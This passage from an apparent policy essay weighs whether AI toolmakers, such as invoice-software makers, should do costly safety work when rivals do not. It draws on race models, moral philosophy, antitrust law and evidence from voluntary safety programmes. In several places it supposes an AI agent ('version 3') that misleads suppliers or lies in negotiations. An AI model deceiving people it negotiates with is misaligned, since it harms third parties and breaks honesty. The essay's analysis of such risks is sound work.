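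In a model of two competing teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They model two AI companies that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a company can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

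The models differ on this mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, whereas the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching their rivals and reacting. Toolmakers are more like those companies, since they release new versions every few months and can see most of what their rivals sell. With a certificate, toolmakers would also be sharing information about safety, whereas the harmful knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* is about capability.

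Fudenberg and Koh also find that the size of the danger determines the kind of game. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is stable, but evenly matched companies cannot sustain restraint. At moderate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and at high risk only restraint is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game, where players choose always to develop safely or always unsafely. If unsafe development carries less than about a 52% chance of losing everything, the only stable outcome is for every player to develop unsafely. Above 92%, the only stable outcome is for every player to develop safely, and between those levels both outcomes are stable. The percentages depend on invented payoffs, but the two models suggest that greater danger alone can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem.

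In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), LaCroix and Mohseni model a larger population, 100 people divided into groups. Each person either makes some sacrifice to follow an ethical guideline or ignores it. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in that group risks losing part of what they have. People sometimes copy others, especially those who are doing better. The guideline spreads more easily when following it takes little sacrifice, when people think failure is likely and serious, when a smaller share of the group must follow it for the group to succeed, and when the groups are small.

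The effect of group size was the most surprising result, and a simple calculation helps explain it. Suppose the group succeeds if at least half its members cooperate. If everyone except one member has a 50% chance of cooperating, that member's choice decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four, 18% in a group of 20 and 8% in a group of 100. A member's effort is therefore more likely to be wasted in a large group.

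LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that agreements should begin with small voluntary groups and a few modest demands. An agreement among eight makers of invoice software to delay payments to new accounts would fit that advice much better than a global code of AI ethics. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, which seems poor advice for a firm that needs its rivals' trust. They describe their results as tentative hypotheses that need evidence from real groups.

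### How a market for narrow tools differs from the frontier race

In Saeri and colleagues' survey, AI experts rated competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities as tied for the most severe of 24 risks. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations carried on as usual. But that risk concerns AI developers and states racing for advantage, and much of what makes their race dangerous is missing from the market for invoice software.

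The first firm to sell a negotiating agent doesn't win the whole market, because customers can switch the next year and later entrants can learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the advantages of entering late often outweigh those of entering first. If ten firms sell invoice software, a careful one protects its own customers and their suppliers even if the other nine are reckless. This differs from the race modelled in *Racing to the Precipice*, where only the winner's safety matters, so a careful team that loses prevents no harm.

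Ordinary competition may even encourage safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Tsoy analyses a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But having more competitors also lowers each firm's profits, which reduces the return on its safety work.

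This optimistic result depends on who bears the losses from accidents. In Tsoy's model, businesses bear them themselves, through lost reputation or fines, and the main measure of welfare leaves out harm to consumers. The model also excludes catastrophes. It therefore fits the firm that bears 30% of the harm better than the firm that bears 5%. A forged payment is fairly close to Tsoy's case, because the customer who loses $4,000 will complain and may leave. But if version 3 misleads a supplier, who isn't a customer, the firm may never hear about it.

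In other ways, cooperation is harder for toolmakers. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so each can watch the others, whereas hundreds of firms may sell office software. Frontier companies may also hold back because one disaster could ruin them all, which is what restrains firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A toolmaker would lose some customers after a scandal over a rival's invoice software, but it probably wouldn't have to close.

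*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, similarly treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That is a reasonable starting point for toolmakers, but unless buyers, insurers or courts reward safe practices once they are common, adopting them is also a prisoner's dilemma.

### What other firms' failure does to a duty

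The analysis so far has assumed that the firm cares only about profit. If the firm also wants to do what it ought to, its competitors' behaviour could remove its duty to do safety work, reduce that duty, or turn it into a duty to seek rules that apply to all of them.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for excusing a firm whose competitors skip safety work. In *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that someone who keeps all their promises when nobody else does only makes themselves prey to others. A toolmaker could add that its sacrifice would be useless, because if it spends $200,000 on safety and raises its prices, customers will move to a careless rival and the same suppliers will suffer.

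Losing customers to a rival that skips safety work can make that work cost more than the harm it prevents, but this happens less often than one might expect. The work costs the firm $200,000 in total, or $500 for each of its 400 customers, and prevents $2,500 of harm for each customer. Even though it no longer protects customers who leave for the rival, it prevents more harm than it costs until 320 of the 400 have left. The firm would probably fail before losing that many, but that is a reason to go back to version 2 rather than to sell version 3 without the safety work.

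American courts don't treat common practice as an excuse either, as the tugboat case showed. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can therefore already carry legal weight. If they are right, a few firms that adopt a sensible standard make it harder for the rest to defend themselves in court, which slightly changes every firm's incentives.

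The argument that a firm's duty shrinks when its competitors skip safety work is stronger for shared projects than for the firm's own product. Suppose a good collection of forged test invoices costs $100,000 to build, and ten firms each have a fair share of $10,000. If seven refuse to pay, the other three would have to pay about $33,000 each to build it. Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that we share the duty to do good with others, and that nobody has to give more than they would if everyone did their part. On this view, each of the three owes only $10,000, and together they could build a smaller collection with $30,000.

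The usual reply is to imagine that you and someone else walk past a pond where two children are drowning, and each of you could easily save one. If the other person walks away, it would be monstrous to save one child and leave the second because you had done your share. David Miller responds in "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011) that when some people shirk, the responsibility remains theirs, and justice doesn't require the others to step in, although they may have humanitarian reasons to. Murphy's limit seems fair for test invoices, where the extra $23,000 buys a modest improvement. It seems much less fair if one of the three firms knows of a weakness that thieves are using this week and could warn everyone with a note that takes two hours to write.

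The third answer comes from writing on shared resources such as fisheries. In "Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons" (2003), Baylor Johnson argues that one person who takes fewer fish can't save the fishery, because others will catch what that person leaves. He argues that people are instead obliged to work toward a collective agreement. For a toolmaker, this might mean supporting a legal minimum for safety work, or inviting its rivals to sign a promise that binds each firm only if the others sign too.

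Marion Hourdequin objected in "Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations" (2010) that the duties to campaign for restraint and to practice it aren't really alternatives. She argued that someone who campaigns for restraint without practicing it lacks integrity, and that people often restrain themselves because they see others do it. Whether she or Johnson has the better case depends partly on the game. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, Johnson is right that an example changes nobody's interests. But in an assurance problem, hesitant firms lack evidence about what others will do, and a visible example gives them some.

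Johnson's argument applies better to fishing than to software. When one boat holds back, it leaves more fish for the others to catch, but when the invoice firm tests version 3, its rivals don't become more careless in response. The firm therefore still has a duty to take care over its own product when its competitors neglect theirs. Its share of joint projects might not grow when others refuse to pay, but it then has an extra reason to ask for common rules. This position agrees with Heath's view that firms shouldn't profit from market failures, but it requires less of a firm whose rivals would take all its customers.

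### Who could change the sums

A trade association could run the certificate, hold the shared test invoices and collect conditional promises. Using an association also fits LaCroix and Mohseni's advice to start small. But members with something to lose could take control of the standard. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit in the US feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that antitrust law could apply to this conduct.

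Associations may also work against what their members say in public. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the AI industry, who says tech companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A toolmaker that joins an association should therefore find out what the association lobbies for.

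Insurers can move a firm from 5% to 30% without any agreement among competitors. If an insurer covers harm to customers and suppliers, and charges $250,000 less to firms that have done the safety work, a firm that wants cover will do the work. According to Kierans and colleagues, research on nuclear security found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, not only on whether they follow the rules. But nuclear operators in the US must have cover, whereas a software firm can usually go without. An insurer also needs to know how often version 3 misleads suppliers, but it has few past claims to learn from, and if it can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it will charge both the same.

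Some problems remain even if a firm pays for all the harm that victims can trace to it. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near-disasters, concedes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that stricter liability would still leave too little safety research, because a company that does the research captures only a small part of the benefit. He also accepts that liability works poorly when harm results from a long chain of causes. If one toolmaker's aggressive product pushes competitors to release theirs too early, people harmed by the competitors' products cannot sue the first toolmaker.

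Buyers have more direct power. A company that pays 30,000 bills a year can refuse to buy payment software without a certificate, and public bodies can write the same condition into their tenders. This should work well against forged invoices, because the buyer loses the money, but it works badly for the small supplier who has to wait 30 days longer to be paid, because the buyer gains from the delay. Buyers may also accept any certificate that satisfies their auditors, and then sellers will look for the cheapest one.

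A company that supplies AI models could set safety rules for many toolmakers at once. Its usage terms might require a person to approve any payment to a new account, and a firm that complied would know that every rival using the same model was bound by the same rule. But the supplier can't easily see whether its customers have disabled the approval step, and it loses revenue if it cuts off a toolmaker. The toolmaker can also switch to another model, including one it can download and run itself. A strict supplier might therefore lose its least careful customers without reducing the overall risk much.

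In Tsoy's model, an AI company's safety work benefits every business that uses its AI, but the company negotiates fees with each one separately and can't collect the full value. It may then do too little safety work, even when the businesses together would pay for more. Ten toolmakers that each pay the company $500,000 a year could offer to fund a joint test, such as one that measures how often its AI lies in negotiations. This would cost less than ten separate tests, and all ten would get the result.

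Investors seem well placed to help, because one fund may own shares in dozens of start-ups. In November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs, an American non-profit, published voluntary commitments on responsible AI for start-ups and their investors, with support from the US Department of Commerce. Start-ups were to get their leaders' backing for responsible AI, be open about their systems, forecast risks and benefits, test their products and keep improving them. Dozens of venture capital firms signed and promised to make reasonable efforts to encourage the companies they funded to take these steps. Some other investors publicly objected that the commitments would hold start-ups back.

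Three years later, there seems to be no public record of how many start-ups changed what they did, or of any investment that a signatory turned down. The pledge may still have worked, since investors question founders in private. But it gave competitors very little assurance. A toolmaker couldn't tell whether a rival with the same kind of backer had tested anything, and an investor could meet the promise of "reasonable efforts" with a single email. An investor could give competitors more assurance by making part of the funding depend on an outside test and letting the start-up publish the result.

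### Whether competitors may agree on safety

Several of these remedies require competitors to talk to each other, which antitrust law restricts. The law exists to stop rivals from replacing competition with agreements that hurt consumers, such as agreements to fix prices. An agreement to delay a risky product can look similar, because customers get less than competition would have given them.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California, alleging that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).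 The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. No court has yet tested the suit's allegations, and public statements of support made on one day may not amount to an agreement. American courts generally want evidence that rivals made a shared commitment, beyond the fact that they acted alike.

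The plaintiffs draw a distinction that is useful to smaller firms. Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that they don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety. Fortune adds that they also accept companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to "collective restraint" in place of "individual accountability". Without collective restraint, only the government can solve a prisoner's dilemma, because individual decisions cause it. In an assurance problem, a firm can do a good deal by acting first and publicly.

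A good motive may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the US once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It said the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for quality and safety as well as price, and that anyone who disagrees should take the matter to Congress.

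Ten toolmakers with a small share of the market face less antitrust risk than four of the world's leading AI companies, but the kind of agreement matters too. The toolmakers can probably publish a collection of forged invoices, warn each other about a new fraud, or set up a voluntary certificate that any seller may earn on the same terms. They can probably also test a supplier's model together if each firm still negotiates its own price. Agreeing not to release version 3 before 2028, to divide up customers, or to add the same $500 safety charge to every contract would be much riskier. The conditional promise is also an agreement between rivals, so it is safer if it commits them only to an outside audit and leaves each firm to decide what to sell, when, and at what price.

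## What voluntary safety programmes achieved in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear operators, carmakers and DNA suppliers have all run safety programmes that went beyond what the law required. The effects of these programmes are hard to measure because companies usually choose whether to join. If members have fewer accidents than other companies, the programme may have made them safer, or safer companies may have been more likely to join. A good study therefore needs to compare members with companies outside the programme whose safety would have changed in much the same way if there had been no programme.

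### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. The main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet one of these practices, "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress.

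King and Lenox compared Responsible Care members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants had to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and scored each plant against others of its size in the same line of business. Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that Responsible Care made its members improve faster.

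The whole industry nearly halved its toxic emissions over the same years. A member could therefore have cited a real fall in its own emissions as proof that the programme worked, even though non-members were improving at least as fast.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals about four years of reductions.

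Because companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. An earlier draft of their paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without any pressure there. This method fails if Dow applies in Louisiana what it learns in New Jersey. The draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, found increases of 7 to 9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

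The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses. They also estimated that the accidents most closely related to the programme's codes fell by 5.75 per 100 plants, more than the fall in all accidents together. That is hard to believe, so the exact sizes deserve little weight, but both methods indicate that the programme reduced members' accidents.

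A likely explanation is that accidents and emissions harm different people. An explosion wrecks the company's plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. King and Lenox suggest that a programme without penalties can still spread good practices if they also benefit the company. Nobody seems to have tested whether this accounts for the difference. If it does, a trade association's advice to toolmakers would help their customers more than the customers' suppliers.

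### What happened when outsiders began to check

The trade association announced in 2002 that members would need a certificate from an independent auditor by the end of 2007. If self-grading had been the programme's main fault, members should then have started to improve faster than other companies.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Neither result proves that certification had no effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could be hard to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

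A 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic and colleagues suggests several reasons why certification achieved so little. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and following up on them, but the standard set no limits on pollution. By 2002, laws and regulations also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The association could expel members that ignored the rules, but critics noted that it had never done so.

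### Certificates and inspections in the workplace

OHSAS 18001, an international standard for health and safety at work, also certified procedures rather than results, but its record is better. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with American injury statistics. Workplaces seeking certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared changes in their injuries. They estimate that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%.

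Few workplaces were certified, roughly 300 according to *Prioritizing people*, a report from BSI, which sells such certificates. Matching also can't rule out that a workplace applies for a certificate just after hiring a manager who takes safety seriously, in which case the manager may deserve the credit.

A Spanish study is less encouraging. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had the certificate. Certified firms reported fewer minor accidents per 1,000 employees than the others (54 against 62) but more deaths (0.59 against 0.05), and only the difference in deaths was statistically significant. The certificate is unlikely to have caused those deaths, since firms in dangerous industries were more likely to seek it. A comparison at one point in time can't separate the danger of the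 work from the effect of the standard. The American study is therefore better evidence of what certification does, but the Spanish one gives buyers reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a supplier is safe.

Government inspections are a useful contrast to voluntary programmes because companies don't choose them. California's safety inspectors picked some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors hadn't chosen. Inspected employers had 9.4% fewer injuries (margin of error about 2% to 18%) and 26% lower injury costs, with no sign that they lost jobs or sales. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. It noted that the researchers had to build their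 comparison group by matching because they didn't know which other workplaces had been in the random draw.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with a proper lottery and 13,251 workplaces. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The 3% figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never visited about a fifth of the workplaces picked and visited about a quarter of those not picked within the next three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%, and that inspectors could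 have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces more carefully.

Certificates and inspections differ in what they involve and which workplaces they reach, so the 20% and 9% figures do not show that certificates work twice as well. To get a certificate, a willing company has to reorganise how it manages safety. A federal inspection is a visit that costs the agency about $3,400, and it can reach workplaces with no interest in safety, which a voluntary certificate would not.

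### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the American utilities that ran reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that INPO worked because the utilities believed another serious accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country, so each company's survival depended on the least careful of the others.

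INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who can tell whether a control room is well run or only looks tidy. INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who understand the business and whose own companies are at risk from that plant's failings.

Embarrassment didn't always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to give the regulator its assessment of a plant. They borrow Rees's description of the regulator as a "gorilla in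 the closet", a threat INPO seldom has to use because every member knows it is there.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. Nobody can say how much of the drop is due to INPO, because all the utilities joined at once and left no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem for programmes in concentrated industries generally. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators were gaining experience.

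The arrangement would be hard to copy in software. Only a few dozen utilities ran reactors, and most had a regional monopoly, so an engineer from another utility didn't work for a competitor. The invoice firm would be much less willing to let a rival's engineers study how it protects its bank keys.

### The promise to fit automatic brakes

Automatic emergency braking is the closest case to the invoice software because it is also a narrow automation tool. It monitors the road ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that together had more than 99% of the American market promised to make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers.

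For the 2017 model year, only four of the 20 carmakers had made the system standard on more than half of their cars. By the end of 2023, the Institute reported that all 20 had met their commitment to fit it to at least 95% of the light vehicles they built for the American market.

Automatic braking also reduces crashes. Jessica Cicchino of the Institute compared cars with the system to cars of the same models without it, in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017). Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 50% less often, and had 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. The main weakness of the comparison is that buyers usually had to pay extra for the system at the time, and people who do so may also drive more carefully.

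Cicchino's figures measure the effect of the brakes, not of the promise to fit them. Carmakers were already fitting more of these systems, partly because the Institute counted them towards its safety awards. The European Union, where many of the 20 companies sell cars, also made them compulsory for all new cars from July 2024. Almost every carmaker signed, so there is again no group of non-members to compare with. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the promise would make the brakes standard three years sooner than regulation could. That is plausible, but it was a forecast by a party to the agreement.

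The promise also required little. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in a single test at 12 or 25 miles per hour, and it didn't have to detect pedestrians. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) found that systems with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27% overall, but found no evidence that they helped on dark roads without street lights. Passing the test also didn't rule out braking when the road was clear, and NHTSA later investigated complaints that some Hondas and Teslas did this.

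In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding rule, which the agency issued in April 2024. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, detect pedestrians in the dark, and pass tests for false braking. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' main trade group objected that the standard wasn't practicable and sued in January 2025 to overturn it. No carmaker has to comply before September 2029, more than 13 years after the promise.

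The promise therefore seems to have achieved the easier part of the job quickly, but many of the companies that made it resisted the harder part through their trade group. It may also have delayed the rule. Two months before the promise, safety campaigners had asked NHTSA for a mandatory standard, and the agency turned them down.

Toolmakers have another reason to be careful with this example. The carmakers promised to add automation, which is a selling point, whereas the invoice firm would be promising to keep a clerk's approval step, which some customers would pay to remove.

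### DNA suppliers and the orders they refuse

Buyers of made-to-order DNA gain even less from their suppliers' safety work. Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers every day, almost always for harmless research. Because somebody could misuse a few sequences to make a dangerous virus or toxin, many suppliers screen both orders and customers. This screening doesn't benefit honest customers and may delay their orders.

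Several large gene suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for screening orders. By the consortium's own estimate, its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes to order, which is impressive for a voluntary scheme. But nobody can measure how much harm the scheme has prevented, since the attack it guards against hasn't happened.

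The suppliers outside the consortium are free riders. They avoid the cost of screening and can offer lower prices or faster delivery, while sharing in whatever public trust the members earn. They also do more damage to the programme than free riders do in most industries, because a supplier that doesn't screen undermines the work of all those that do. Invoice software is more like automatic brakes, in that a car without them doesn't make other cars' brakes less effective.

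Governments have begun to act on the view that the market alone won't get every supplier to screen. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2023 President Biden ordered that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen, which would have used federal research spending to encourage the practice. President Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the resulting framework. Members of Congress have introduced bills to make screening compulsory, and the European Commission proposed a legal duty in December 2025. Some large suppliers support a law, which is unsurprising, since it would make competitors that don't screen bear the same costs.

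### What pressure from the law adds

Companies may keep voluntary promises better when regulators are watching. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that monitor themselves, report their own violations and fix them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that plants that did this later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. The improvement was clear among plants with clean records, but the study found no evidence of it among plants with a history of violations. Government inspectors also visited the clean plants less often afterwards.

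Toffel and Short argue that a company's report of its own violation is informative because it invites a penalty, even if a reduced one. A company can sign most codes of conduct for almost nothing. By the same reasoning, an invoice firm that publishes how many forged test bills it paid tells buyers more than one that signs a statement of principles.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied when companies follow through on such commitments, using American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of penalties, perhaps because some mainly wanted to remove the threat. Plants with poor records again did worse. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation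 can't replace ordinary enforcement. A weakness of both studies is that the plants volunteered, so those that followed through may have been planning to improve anyway.

A law can also change companies' behaviour by requiring them to publish a number. From 2013 the UK made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to other European firms, with no significant change in their gross margins. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft of the paper put it at 14 to 18%, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated about 16%. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power generation in 2013, which could make comparisons with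 other countries misleading.

Saeri and colleagues cite the 8% figure to argue that companies should disclose their AI risks. The comparison is encouraging, but AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide that every company can report. Toolmakers would first need to agree on a measure, such as what share of the forged invoices in a common test set their software pays.

### Which conditions carry over to software

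In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King says that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and evaluate them clearly and impartially, often with outside help. The table compares the programmes on these conditions.

| Programme | Who checks, and what | Penalty for failing | Threat of law | Result |
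|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Members grade themselves | Expulsion, never used | Strong at first | No cut in pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, with certification | Auditors check management systems | Loss of certificate | Law already covered most of it | No detectable change |
| OHSAS 18001 | Auditors check management systems | Loss of certificate | Ordinary safety law | About 20% fewer injuries in the US, unclear in Spain |
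| INPO | Other operators inspect the plant at work | Embarrassment, then the regulator | Very strong | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
| Automatic brakes | Outsiders test the cars and publish how many have the system | Bad publicity | Moderate | Nearly all new cars |
| DNA screening | Mostly the suppliers themselves | None for non-members | Growing | About 80% of capacity |

Six cases are too few to prove much, but they are evidence against the common view that outside audits make voluntary programmes work. Auditors checked management systems under both Responsible Care and OHSAS 18001, yet the two programmes had quite different results. In the two programmes with the biggest changes, outsiders examined the product or the plant itself. What the company stands to gain also seems to matter, since workplace accidents and unsold cars cost it money directly.

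Checking the product itself is easier for invoice software than for a chemical works. A tester can buy a copy, feed it 200 forged bills and publish how many it pays. The tester would have to keep some of the forgeries secret, or firms would tune their software to pass. Updates are a bigger difficulty, because a carmaker sells much the same brakes for several years, whereas the invoice firm might switch to a new model within weeks of a test, making the result of very little use to a buyer. A test also can't show how customers have set up the approval step.

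Penalties are weak in any trade association, and King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit them further. The assurance problem also arises here, because losing a certificate hurts a toolmaker only if buyers insist on one.

A shared reputation held the nuclear utilities together, but makers of office software hardly have one. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that these codes emerged in industries that citizens and governments saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Few people have any opinion of invoice software, and if one product fails badly, its rivals may gain customers. A disaster might make buyers wary of all AI agents, but thousands of companies make them, too many for their chief executives to meet in one room and shame each other. A shared reputation can also lead an industry to work on its image instead of its conduct,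 which King and Lenox think is part of what went wrong with Responsible Care.

Makers of invoice software also face little legal threat, at least for now. But Short and Toffel's results suggest that regular scrutiny matters more than threats, and scrutiny doesn't have to come from a government. A customer that pays 30,000 bills a year could add ten forged ones to its own queue each month without warning the software maker, and tell other customers how many the software failed to catch.

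## What voluntary safety practice has achieved in AI companies

An AI company may not do the safety work it promises, and even the work it does may not prevent any harm. Researchers have studied in some detail what AI companies say about safety, but they can observe what the companies do only from outside, and hardly anyone has tested whether the work reduces harm.

### What large companies admit

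Saeri and colleagues measured how often large companies acknowledge that a risk exists, which a company must do before it can promise to reduce it. They collected 539 annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 picked at random from the next 900. They counted a risk as acknowledged if the company said anywhere that the risk exists or matters, even without describing a response.

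Thirty-two of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. The table covers the 53 that develop specialised AI and the 13 that develop general-purpose models. Some companies do both.

| Risk | Specialised developers | General-purpose developers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 49% | 85% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 34% | 62% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 26% | 46% |
| Misalignment | 4% | 15% |
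| Harm from AI systems interacting | 2% | 8% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% | 0% |

Only two of the 53 specialised developers mentioned misalignment and one mentioned harmful interactions, although the experts in the earlier survey considered such companies highly responsible for both. Across all the risks, Saeri and colleagues found no apparent link between how responsible the experts considered a company for a risk and whether the company acknowledged it.

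They suggest that companies left to choose will report the risks that could cost them money and neglect those that fall on other people. The table fits this pattern. Discrimination can lead to a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers have a reason to mention it in the annual report, but nobody sues a company for taking part in the AI race. Some companies may also leave out a risk because it hardly applies to them. For example, a drug company whose model only ranks molecules for a chemist to test may not have much misalignment to worry about.

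A company can manage a risk without talking about it. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described some step they take against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk the step was for. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that doesn't mention a risk is managing it.

The figures are weak evidence about small toolmakers, because even the smallest company in the sample is worth billions of dollars and has a legal department and investors who read its reports. A 20-person firm has neither, so it probably publishes less, whatever it does in private.

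### Promises to the White House

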